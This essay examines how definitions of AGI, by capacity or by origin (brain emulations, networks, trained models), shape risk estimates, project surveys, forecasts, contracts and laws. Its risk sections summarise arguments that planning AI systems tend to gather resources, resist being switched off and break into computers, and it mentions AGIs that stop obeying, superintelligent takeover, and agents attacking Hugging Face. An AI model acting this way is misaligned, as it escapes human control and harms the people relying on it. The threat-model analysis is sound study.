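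*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives another example of how origin matters. In one of its scenarios, the hazard is a superintelligent AI that makes bioweapons and drones and causes human extinction. That description would fit an AI of any origin, but the main safeguard is to halt model development at an appropriate point, such as when models are close to automating AI research to a dangerous degree. Halting model training might not stop a hazard that came from an emulation project. Analysts therefore need to know a system's origin to choose the right safeguard, even if they define the hazard by what the system can do.

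### Who is responsible?

A programmed system has a developer whom regulators can inspect and courts can hold liable. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, which warns against building AGI soon, describes AGI as the project of a handful of massive private companies. A government can regulate a handful of companies much more easily than the whole internet.

Sotala and Yampolskiy review several proposals that work only if there is a project to regulate. One would give universities review boards for AGI research, like those that oversee medical experiments. Another would let a federal board forbid research that created an undue risk to human survival. A third is an international treaty that would require states to regulate dangerous research once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern.

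A brain emulation would also have a developer to whom such rules could apply, because someone would have to run the project. The cost estimates in section 5 suggest that the project would be expensive enough to be hard to overlook.

Networks are harder to regulate. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards might work less well for networked AI, because it could emerge from existing infrastructure. They still include networks, which would be the first thing to exclude if responsibility were the reason for an origin condition. Excluding networks would leave the most difficult case outside any rule that applied only to "AGI". Even ordinary software can lack a single responsible developer. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that when a project publishes its code, people anywhere can work on it.

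A condition on how a system was made might still appeal to regulators because it is easier to check than what the system can do. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to establish criteria have failed. An inspector could usually find out whether a company had trained a system or copied it from a brain. But this would not help the inspector tell AGI from narrow AI, because developers also build narrow systems such as chess engines.

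The law might also need a separate category for emulations because copying, modifying or deleting a working copy of a person's mind, as companies routinely do with software, would raise questions about consent and rights. A court might have to decide whether the emulation was responsible for its own actions. Chalmers mentions that emulations raise difficult issues about their social, legal and political role. These issues would exist even if the emulation were no more capable or dangerous than the original person.

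### Definitions by capacity

Most authors discussed here define general intelligence by what a system can do, and either accept emulations or leave the question open.

| Source | What the system must do | Brain emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Have about human-level or greater intelligence in all respects | Separate from AGI |
| Fitzgerald and colleagues | Reason across a wide range of domains | A type of AGI |
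| Chalmers, defining "AI" | Be at least as intelligent as an average person | A type of AI |
| Everitt and colleagues | Equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks | A possible route to AGI |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Perform at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones | Not specified in the definition |
| Eth | Reach human level | One of three main routes to AGI |

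Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the term AGI doesn't necessarily presume a human-like intelligence. But they don't rule one out, since they list human-like architectures among the most promising long-term approaches to safety. Several of their reasons for expecting AGI to become powerful quickly would also apply to emulations. They expect companies to be able to copy an AGI cheaply, and perhaps to run it much faster than a human brain. Both advantages come from running on a computer, whether or not anyone designed the mind.

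Everitt and colleagues give a further reason to focus on capacity. They use Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence (section 3) because they think it measures what matters for control. If two agents in a shared environment have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. An emulation and a trained model with the same abilities would be equally hard to outwit, whatever their origins. But they might have different goals, so their origins could still affect whether a conflict arose.

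Defining AGI by capacity also makes hybrids easier to classify. Barrett and Baum's "novel design" includes any AI whose design is at least partly not based on the brain, and their "whole brain emulation" is an AI that emulates an entire human brain. An emulated brain with an artificial memory attached fits both descriptions. Their tree also separates neuromorphic AI from AGI, so a neuromorphic system that matched people in all respects would fit both categories. A test of what the system can do would avoid both problems, though systems near the threshold would still be hard to classify.

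Even an author who defines AGI by capacity has to decide what "artificial" means. Chalmers considers people who enhance their brains with surgery, drugs or implants, and stipulates that at least those whose thinking relies partly on nonbiological components count as artificial. Under this rule, a sufficiently intelligent person with a brain implant could count as AI+ even though nobody designed most of that person's mind. Another author could reasonably choose a different rule, perhaps that the whole mind must run on a computer, and an emulation would qualify under either one.

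Emulations might have rights and would need different safeguards, which are good reasons to treat them as a separate category in a law or a risk model. The other two arguments matter for narrower research questions. Extendibility bears on which routes lead to superintelligence, and the source of a system's goals bears on how developers can control those goals. None of these arguments shows that an emulation with the required abilities would not be an AGI. Authors who want to discuss only software that people write or train can say "designed AGI" to make clear that they are leaving out emulations.

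## Which risks each definition brings in or leaves out

A definition of AGI can't make any system more or less dangerous, but it affects which systems people examine when they study "AGI risk". Four imaginary systems show how much this matters:

- a coding agent that writes software very well but is weak at most other things
- an emulation of an ordinary adult, such as the bus driver in section 5
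- a network of a hundred specialised services and a router, in which one of the services writes software
- a single trained model that can handle most kinds of mental work

The table applies the three capacity conditions from sections 2 to 4 and the condition from section 7 that only programmed systems count. It compares every system with an ordinary adult, so the verdicts differ only because the conditions differ.

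| System | Devises procedures and writes programs | Does or learns a wide range of tasks | Matches human cognition | Is a programmed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Yes, at least when someone else defines the problem | Doubtful: it would have to build the tools it lacks | No: it has too many gaps | Yes: developers trained it |
| Emulated adult | Doubtful: she devises procedures but can't code yet | Yes: she can learn most ordinary jobs | Yes, if the emulation is accurate | No: no developer designed her mind |
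| Network of services | Yes: one service writes software | Doubtful: it depends on the router | Doubtful: it may have no shared memory | Doubtful: people wrote the parts, but perhaps nobody designed the whole |
| Broad trained model | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: it may not keep new memories | Yes, in the loose sense that includes training |

A programming course would resolve the doubt about the driver, and a test of recall in later sessions would resolve the doubt about the trained model. The network is harder to classify. If one team built the router, the whole network is a programmed system, but if the services were connected through a market, it is unclear whether anyone programmed the system that does the work.

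Of the four systems in the table, the programmed-only condition clearly excludes only the brain emulation. The emulation is also the only one that clearly matches human cognition.

### Designed agents with the wrong goals

The danger writers most often link to AGI is that a designed system will pursue something its developers didn't intend. Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that such a system could be dangerous without being hostile, because indifference to human survival could be enough. In their example, a machine whose goal is to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains to give them desires that are easy to satisfy.

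Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argue that very different goals lead to similar behaviour. Extra resources help with almost any goal, and a system that is switched off can't pursue its goal. A system that plans well will therefore tend to gather resources, protect itself and break into other computers, whether its final goal is to cure a disease or to win at chess.

This argument has no premise about how the system came about. It requires the system to have goals, the ability to plan and some freedom to act, and a system can have all of these without being general. The coding agent in the table fails the test of human cognition, so someone who defines AGI by that test would leave it out of a study of AGI risk. But breaking into computers is a programming task, so the agent has one of the skills most important to the argument.

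Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a slower danger. Companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AGIs until they could no longer replace the AGIs, even if the AGIs stopped obeying them. This danger depends more on breadth, since a system that makes one kind of decision is easier to replace than one that makes most of them.

### An economy of copies

Emulations raise a danger that doesn't require anyone's goals to go wrong. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is considering whether to let someone pay for a copy of her:

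1. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living.
2. The copy can start work at once, because it already knows contract law. It can even borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.
3. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies for as long as lawyers earn more than the lowest income she would accept.
4. The extra lawyers push wages down until they approach that income.

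Even if most emulated lawyers refused to be copied, one who agreed could supply any number of workers. A large fraction of all contract lawyers might eventually be copies of the same woman.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $4,000 a year and training a lawyer costs $500,000. With 100,000 copies, training comes to $5 each, so the wage would be about $4,000 a year, leaving aside whatever it takes to get emulations to compete. That would be enough for an emulation to live on but not for a human lawyer in a rich country.

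In his later book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to displace people in most jobs and the world economy to double as often as every few weeks. In a 2016 critique on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan granted that emulation works but complained that the reasoning from that premise "simply isn't very rigorous". He was especially sceptical of the growth rate. The argument about wages needs fewer assumptions, mainly that copying is cheap, lenders will fund it and the law allows it. Whether the law allows it is a political choice, and Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could keep pay higher.

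Hanson expects total wealth to rise despite low wages, so people who owned shares or land might do very well. He would rather tax emulations than try to delay them. People with only their labour to sell would depend on such a tax or on other people's generosity.

Excluding emulations from the definition of AGI would not remove this danger, because developers can copy trained software as well. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AGI of any origin. If companies can add AGIs faster than they can add factories and equipment, labour becomes plentiful relative to both, and wages fall. Better technology could offset this for a time by making labour more productive. In the long run, however, land and energy would be scarce, and according to the article it is highly plausible that human wages would fall below what people need to live on.

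### The welfare of emulations

Emulated people could also be victims. Hanson points out that a thief who stole a single copy of someone could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. The torture would leave no direct physical evidence. He expects emulations to be very careful about security, perhaps preferring bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in.

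Brain emulation could cause harm before it worked properly. Hanson thinks slightly flawed models, such as ones that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Such a model might fail all three capacity conditions in the table, but if it could suffer, failing to count as AGI would not reduce its suffering.

People disagree about whether an emulation would feel anything. Hanson argues that it must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original brain, and that many people will therefore believe that it does. The same question arises about trained models, but their behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling because they learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote, whereas an emulation would talk about pain because it reproduced the processes that make a person do so.

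A risk study that covers only what AGI might do to people will miss this danger, however it defines AGI. If the definition leaves out emulations, the omission is harder to notice.

### Which route is safest?

Eth ranks emulation as the safest of his three routes to AGI, followed by AGI that programmers design from the ground up, and then neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous. On a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain, the line would fall and then rise steeply, like a J. Borrowing from the brain makes a system messier, so it is harder to give it chosen values, but a system that copies a whole person also gets that person's compassion and other values. Neuromorphic AI borrows enough from the brain to be messy but doesn't copy a whole person, so it doesn't get that compassion.

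He gives several more reasons for trusting emulations:

- Brains tolerate small errors, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might still be safe.
- Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about recognising antisocial people.
- Billions of human-level minds exist, and none of them has taken over the world.
- A brain's messy structure would probably slow down any attempt at rapid self-improvement.

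Bostrom agrees that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three but, as Eth reads him, leans towards building designed AGI first. The argument is that designed AGI will eventually be the most powerful kind, so humanity will have to get through its arrival anyway, and starting with emulations would add another dangerous transition. Eth replies that emulated researchers, who could think faster than people, would make the arrival of designed AGI safer.

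This disagreement depends on whether emulations would reduce the later risk from designed AGI by enough to offset the risk they bring themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designed AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if people build it without emulations, and that the arrival of emulations has a 5% chance of causing one. Building emulations first is then safer only if they reduce the later risk from 20% to below about 16%. If they halve it to 10%, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9), or 14.5%.

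But a project that aims at brain emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, because researchers who had learned only some of the brain's methods could use them in AI before anyone copied a whole brain. If neuromorphic AI carried a total risk of 40%, attempting emulation would be riskier than building designed AGI directly whenever the chance of ending up with neuromorphic AI exceeded about 22%. Bostrom thinks this possibility may be a reason to promote designed AGI even if emulation itself is safer. Eth wants to speed up work on tiny neural probes because he thinks emulation needs them more than neuromorphic AI does.

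Economic competition weakens Eth's case. He hopes that people would choose especially ethical candidates for emulation, but he concedes that in an economy like the one Hanson describes, employers would select whoever was most profitable. Hanson expects such workers to be patient, law-abiding and good at preparing for disasters, which would help, but the same competition could lead firms to treat safeguards as optional.

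The ranking also dates from 2017, when Eth could still contrast messy brains with cleaner designed software. Today's trained models are messy too, since their behaviour depends on numbers that nobody wrote (section 7). This removes much of the reason to think designed AGI is safer than neuromorphic AI. It doesn't affect the argument that a copied person would have human values.

### Harm with no single author

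A network can do harm even when every part works as its developers intended. Suppose a hospital's ordering program buys extra stock of a drug whenever the price rises, in case of a shortage, and a wholesaler's pricing program raises the price whenever orders increase. Each rule is reasonable, but together they could drive up the price until other hospitals can't get the drug. An engineer who inspected either program would find no mistaken goal to correct. A remedy would have to change how the programs interact, perhaps by limiting how quickly prices or orders could rise.

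Rapid automated trading contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, an example Sotala and Yampolskiy mention. The trading programs were narrow, and nobody would have called the market an AGI, but a network with general abilities could fail in the same way in many more areas of life.

Legal responsibility is another problem. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that ordinary liability, in which a court looks for the party at fault, will not be enough for advanced AI, because many companies may have helped create a dangerous system and none may fully understand it. He proposes joint and several liability, which makes every responsible party liable and leaves them to divide the cost among themselves. In the drug example, this might get the patients compensation from both companies, but it would not by itself show either company what to change.

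Competition can also defeat precautions that work for a single system. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the concern that if many AGIs compete, those least burdened by goals such as respecting human values may prevail. They conclude that most or nearly all AGIs must be safe, unless something prevents the others from doing serious harm.

### How a danger drops out of an estimate

Barrett and Baum's fault tree (section 7) shows how a definition can change an estimate of risk. Their catastrophe requires six conditions, one of which is that somebody creates a seed AI. With the invented figures from section 7, the chance of that is 37%, or 30% from designed software alone. If the other five conditions, such as the failure of containment, have a 20% chance of all holding once a seed AI exists, the 37% figure gives a 7.4% risk of catastrophe.

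Suppose an analyst decides that emulations are not AGI, deletes their branch and publishes the remaining 6% as "the risk from AGI". This lowers the estimate by almost a fifth without making the world any safer. The 6% is correct for designed software, but a government that took it for the whole risk from advanced AI would underestimate that risk.

The outcome at the top of the tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that seizes a decisive advantage. This excludes falling wages and enslaved copies, even with the emulation branch in place, because neither requires a superintelligence. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other AI scenarios could also do great harm.

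A literature review can also leave out risks through its search terms and definitions. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles. Their search terms included "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence" and "strong AI", but nothing about emulation, uploading or networks. They used "AGI" to mean "non-human agents" with intelligence at or above the human level. It is unclear whether this definition covers emulated people, who may count as human, or loose networks, which may not count as agents.

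The review included 16 articles, one of them Barrett and Baum's. Its summary of that paper lists takeoff, containment and the safety of the AI's goals as the risks, but leaves out the paper's branch for emulation. The global brain appears in the review as a safety measure, because another article recommends linking AGI closely to it. None of the review's six categories of risk covers mistreatment of emulated people or harm that nobody in particular caused.

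Only three of the 16 articles described what their AGI would do. McLean and colleagues consider this a significant limitation because most formal risk assessment methods require a description of the system's tasks and goals. A better search would have found more kinds of system but would not have fixed this limitation.

### When one remedy has to fit everything

Including every kind of system under "AGI" avoids these omissions, but a rule that suits one kind may not suit another. For example, a rule might require the developer of an AGI that causes serious harm to shut it down, correct its goals and delete the faulty copies. This is sensible for a trained model. If an emulated bus driver caused a fatal accident, however, the rule would mean altering her personality without her consent and perhaps killing thousands of people who had her memories but had done nothing wrong. The rule would have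 no clear effect on the two drug programs, since neither has a faulty goal and they may belong to different companies.

Even systems of the same kind can need different treatment. Aguirre recommends building networks of AI tools and ordinary software in which only the whole is both highly capable and highly general, and people can understand and control what the parts do. Patchwork AGI (section 6) could have the same abilities with nobody in charge. A definition based only on what a network can do would put both in the same category, although Aguirre offers the first as a way to avoid the dangers of AGI.

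### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre tries to define AGI by what makes it dangerous. He reads the letters A, G and I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute risks arise when a system has a high degree of all three. He defines "full" AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help or oversight. He admits that no human meets this standard.

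He would make liability follow the same pattern. Companies that built or ran a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even without proof of negligence. The rules would be more lenient for a system that clearly lacked one of the properties. His examples are a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable, a self-driving car that is autonomous but narrow, and a capable, general system that is "passive" and mostly can't act by itself.

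Of the four systems in the table, the trained model comes closest to full AGI, if it is expert at most things and its owners let it act alone. The coding agent is too narrow. The emulated driver has autonomy and generality but only ordinary ability, so Aguirre's definition would leave her out, along with the dangers of mass copying and mistreatment. A million copies that shared their work might meet the definition if a court treated them as one system.

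The opposing view is that a narrow system can be just as dangerous if it specializes in a hazardous field. Aguirre partly accepts this. He says in a note to his licensing proposal that an expert virology AI should probably face stricter rules than its generality would suggest, even if it is passive. Such a system could help cause a disaster without autonomy or breadth of its own, because a person misusing it could supply both.

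The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face (section 6) is a current example from cybersecurity. The agents ran on broadly capable models, so the attack doesn't prove that a narrow system could have done it. But it relied mainly on the agents' skill with software and their ability to plan and work together. A coding agent that knew nothing about medicine or history might have done as much damage.

Aguirre's three properties are therefore a better guide to the risk of losing control of a system than to the risk of misuse. A single skill may be enough for misuse, so regulators would need a separate list of skills that call for strict rules wherever they appear. The properties are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on any one of them tends to increase the others, so a company that tried to build a system that excels only at programming might end up with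 one that has broader abilities.

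## Which projects, forecasts and rules count as being about AGI

Surveys of research, forecasts and contracts also depend on definitions, and their authors have published enough counts, dates and terms to show how much.

### Counting research projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum tried to list every active project working towards AGI. He found 45, mostly in universities and companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the search in 2020 and found 72, with a presence in 37 countries. Only four were large, with about 50 or more full-time staff: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two, both based in Lausanne, built computer models of brains.

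Fitzgerald and colleagues used these rules to decide what to include:

- The project had to describe its goal as AGI, or be trying to build something that counts as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence.
- It had to show some public sign of activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper or a website update. A project that closed in 2019 still counted.
- A project that worked only on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, counted only if it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI.
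- Basic neuroscience, computer hardware and safety research did not count on their own. Nor did 39 projects that advertised work on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing any.

A reader who thinks brain emulations are not AGI can count the projects again using the survey's appendix. Two small projects are borderline. NDEYSS, on the code-sharing site GitHub, had the eventual goal of uploading minds, and the company Prome said its software emulated an animal's brain.

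| Projects on the list | Number | Countries | Large projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 37 | 4 |
| Without Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project | 70 | 31 | 2 |
| Also without NDEYSS and Prome | 68 | 31 | 2 |

Leaving the Human Brain Project off the list hardly changes the number of projects, but it removes half of the large ones. It also removes six countries, including Spain and Denmark, whose only link to AGI research on the list was that project. The European Commission had committed about $1 billion to it over ten years, as much as Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, so leaving it out gives a very different picture of where the money was going.

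Even someone who accepts emulations as AGI could have left out both Lausanne brain projects. Blue Brain's stated goal was to reconstruct and simulate the mouse brain, which would produce neither a copy of a particular mouse nor human-level intelligence. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered two similar projects, the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and Brain/MINDS in Japan, and rejected them as basic neuroscience. Baum's 2017 list already included both Lausanne projects, although his risk model from the same year kept emulation separate from AGI (section 7).

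The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, though its research platform, EBRAINS, continues. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and a new nonprofit, the Open Brain Institute, carries on some of its work. Neither project produced an emulation of a whole mouse or human brain.

The rule about deep learning probably distorted the results more than the decision about emulations did. Fitzgerald and colleagues adopted it because there were too many deep learning projects to examine each one. They considered Google Brain, Google's own deep learning group, but excluded it because it focused on narrow AI. Yet its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

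Most of the increase from 45 projects in the first survey to 72 in the second came from finding projects that already existed. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 24 had already been active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues found most of the new ones by searching GitHub and Crunchbase, a database of companies, which Baum had not done. They revised the 2017 figure to at least 70, which makes the increase about two. Some of the smallest projects appeared to be one person's hobby, but each counts as much as DeepMind in the total.

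### Forecasts for different kinds of AGI

Two forecasts of AGI may give different dates because they use different definitions or because different people made them. The best way to isolate the effect of the definition is to ask the same people for dates under several definitions.

The research group AI Impacts came close to this in its 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compare the medians with those from a year earlier:

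| Target | Median in the 2022 survey | Median in the 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The 69-year gap between the 2023 medians is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues say full automation also requires economic deployment, which would explain a delay, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both targets.

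A more likely explanation is that the two wordings made respondents think of different things. "Every task" may suggest short pieces of work, such as translating a page, while "every occupation" suggests surgeons and head teachers with years of responsibility. Since AI researchers' median answers to two questions that mean almost the same thing were seven decades apart, neither median should carry much weight as a prediction of a particular year.

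The change between surveys is better evidence, because AI Impacts repeated its questions and both medians moved to earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier. They warn, however, that asking about the same target differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is as much as the median for high-level machine intelligence moved in a year.

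The forecasting website Metaculus sets out its targets in much more detail. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Each target is a list of tests that one system must pass:

| Ability | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by text | Pass a two-hour Turing test with determined questioners, who can also send images and audio |
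| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | No separate test |
| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions |
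| Programming | None | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding exercises, at the first attempt |

The four-year gap between the two targets is more plausibly due to the model car, since assembling one takes dexterity as well as planning. Only the later target includes programming, but that probably isn't the reason for the gap, because the APPS problems resemble job interview questions and are much shorter than the tasks on which METR measures current models (section 2). The 2032 date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, and could mislead someone who wants to know when AI will do most office work.

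Leading language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include many SAT papers. A model could therefore be good enough at mathematics for the earlier target and still fail to qualify because nobody could confirm what it had trained on. Forecasters have to predict whether AI will have the required abilities, and also whether anyone will build a suitable system and test it under these conditions.

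Metaculus also requires the system to be unified, rather than a collection of parts that each specialise in one test. This excludes the Kludge AI from section 1. A team of agents might qualify if it could also handle many other problems and explain what it was doing. The rules don't exclude emulations, but the emulated bus driver from section 5 would fail the coding exercises. AI Impacts' wording, "unaided machines", leaves even more room for networks and emulations. Few forecasters expect either to arrive before designed software, so including them probably has little effect on the forecast dates, which depend far more on the choice of abilities.

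People can also disagree about when a single definition will be met. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two decades before their median date.

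The automated coder described in section 2 is a narrower target than any of these. Forecasts for it come mainly from small specialist groups, such as the AI Futures Project, and not from AI Impacts' respondents or the public on Metaculus. Subtracting a specialist's date for an automated coder from Metaculus's date for general AI would not show the time between the two, because the specialist might also expect general AI much sooner than Metaculus forecasters do.

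### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI affected which OpenAI technology Microsoft could use. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which its charter defined by economically valuable work (section 3). OpenAI therefore had a financial interest in a decision that its own board would make using its own definition.

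Declaring AGI early would have let OpenAI keep its newest systems from Microsoft, its largest investor, so Microsoft would have benefited from a late declaration. Because the charter's definition (section 3) is vague, lawyers could have argued at length over whether a system met it.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. This test is easier to check than the standard in OpenAI's charter, but it is a poor measure of generality. A narrow system that designed very profitable drugs might pass. A system that could do everything people do might fail if competitors had driven its price down.

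OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

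Aguilera Briones describes a further amendment in April 2026, which made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and ended the link between the remaining payments and technological milestones. The companies haven't publicly explained why they made the change or said whether the panel still has a role. Aguilera Briones points out that they also haven't publicly said that they found the AGI trigger unworkable.

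Under these terms, a declaration of AGI has much less commercial effect than before. Under the 2019 terms, if OpenAI's board had made a statement like Greg Brockman's about GPT-6 Astra (section 3), Microsoft could have lost access to the model. By the time Brockman spoke, whether Astra was AGI had little bearing on the payments between the two companies.

Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate because only they had to agree. A vague definition of AGI in a law would bind every company and agency the law affected until the legislature changed it.

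### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't use the term AGI. It defines "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models" separately and sets different duties for each.

An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may or may not adapt after release. This definition doesn't require generality, so a program that only sorts job applications can qualify.

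A general-purpose AI model has to display significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many other products. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data as one example of how such a model can be produced. It doesn't require the model to match people at anything, so its capability requirement is much weaker than those in most definitions of AGI, and many current language models meet it.

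An emulated bus driver would probably be an AI system under the Act. She would run on a machine and work out what to do from what she saw and heard. The Act only requires that a system be designed to *operate* with some autonomy, and the engineers who built the emulation would have designed it to do that, even though nobody designed her mind.

She might also count as a general-purpose AI model, since she could do many different tasks and a company could put copies of her into many products. But in practice, regulators look at training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

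The driver did most of her learning in a human brain, so her training might count as using very little computation, depending on whether regulators included the work of fitting the model to the scan. She could fall below both thresholds despite having more general abilities than some models above them. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and the Commission can classify a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds. Still, a definition based on capacity can favour systems of one origin once officials need something easy to measure.

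Networks raise a different problem. The Act gives most of its duties to providers, the companies that put an AI system or model on the market under their own name. Suppose the museum's transcriber, translator and analyst in section 6 came from three firms, and a fourth firm sold them with the router as one service. The fourth firm would be the provider of the whole system. But if none of the specialists was general enough to be a general-purpose model, the duties for such models might not apply to anyone, because they cover models and only the system as a whole would be general.

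If the agents instead found one another through an online market, the whole system might have no provider. Each firm would be responsible for its own agent, and the museum would have some duties as the user. No company would have to assess what all the agents could do together, so the rules could cover every part of a patchwork AGI without covering the system as a whole.

The Act exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, so a laboratory that kept its emulation for research would avoid the issue for a while. None of the Act's definitions covers the possibility that the system is a person who needs protection.

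### Fixing the definition first

Published in June 2026, Aguilera Briones's proposal is that people should agree on a definition, and on who will apply it, before they judge whether AGI has arrived. It rates definitions on five criteria:

- **Test:** would competent examiners who applied the definition agree on the result?
- **Breadth:** does it require ability in different fields, in a way that nobody can adjust after seeing how a system performs?
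- **Autonomy:** does it say whether the system must act on its own?
- **Standard:** does it specify what or whom to compare the system with?
- **Stability:** will the same rule give comparable results over time?

The ratings are high, partial or low. Aguilera Briones doesn't add them up, because a total would hide the differences that matter.

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
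|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

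None of these definitions does well on every criterion. DeepMind's gets the only high rating for autonomy because it has a separate scale for it. Chollet's is only partly stable because ARC-AGI-2 is harder than its predecessor, so scores on the two are not comparable. A list like Metaculus's would probably do well on testing and stability, since its tasks are fixed, but less well on breadth.

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from each verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change it. The original OpenAI clause would do badly in this audit even if the charter's wording had been clear. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that import their definitions. The 19 countries in one Latin American index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive only about 1.12% of its investment in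 AI. These countries have little say over the benchmarks that their regulators may adopt.

The audit is the most useful part of the proposal, because technical comparisons of definitions usually leave out these questions. The ratings still need an independent check (section 1), and they suit only one purpose. Aguilera Briones chose the criteria for settling public disputes, and accepts that a rule meant to trigger early precautions might reasonably tolerate more false alarms. A regulator writing such a rule could prefer a definition that was rated poorly in the table.

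### Naming capabilities instead

The opposing view is that laws should name specific capabilities and leave out AGI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, does much of this. It covers catastrophic risks from conduct such as giving expert-level help with making biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the developer's control. A court could find that a model had carried out such a cyberattack without deciding whether the model was generally intelligent.

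Sarma and colleagues take a similar approach to planning. They define AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work, but they recommend that governments reconsider their plans when more specific events occur. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Officials could notice either event without agreeing on what AGI is.

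A rule that names capabilities also covers narrow systems that a rule about AGI would miss, such as the expert virology AI in section 8. But people would still have to decide what counts as expert-level help or a software project lasting several weeks. SB 53 covers only models trained on a broad set of data with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it probably wouldn't cover an emulation, which might also fall outside the European thresholds. A law can therefore avoid the word "AGI" and still exclude systems because of how they were made.

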